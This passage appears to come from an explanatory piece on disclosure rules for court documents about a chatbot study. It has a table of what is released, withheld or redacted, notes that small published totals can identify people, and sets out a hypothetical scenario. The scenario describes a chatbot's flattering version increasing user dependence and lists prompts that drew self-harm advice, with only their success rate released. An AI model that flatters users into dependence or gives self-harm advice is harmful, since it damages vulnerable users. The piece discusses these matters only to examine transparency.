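| Final report, questionnaire and slides | Released, with the names of the staff responsible | 28 August 2028 |
| Decision to keep the flattering version | Released, but the company may dispute the usage figures | 28 August 2028, or after the arbiter's decision, due by 26 November |
| Participants' survey answers | Totals released; individual answers only for approved researchers | Totals on 28 August 2028 |
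| Conversations with the chatbot | Withheld from the public; approved researchers can read a sample in a secure room | No public release |
| Code and training settings | Redacted where they contain real trade secrets | Claims reviewed from 28 August 2029 |
| Prompts that made the chatbot give self-harm advice | Success rate released; prompts withheld | Rate on 28 August 2028 |
| Staff messages about the results | Released without private remarks, if the company kept them | 28 August 2028 |
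| Email asking a lawyer about legal risk | Withheld as privileged, but listed in the log | No release unless a court rejects the claim |

Even published totals could identify people when the groups are small. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a study of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 such people. Publishing that number is safe, but a table that split them by age, state and occupation might let a relative recognise one of them.

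A reader of the released report could see that flattery increased dependence and that the company knew this when it kept the flattering version. The reader could not check how staff had classified the conversations, and by August 2028 the company would probably have replaced both versions. If the company repeated the study in 2029, a 1998-style rule would require it to publish the results only if it handed them over in another lawsuit and no protective order covered them.
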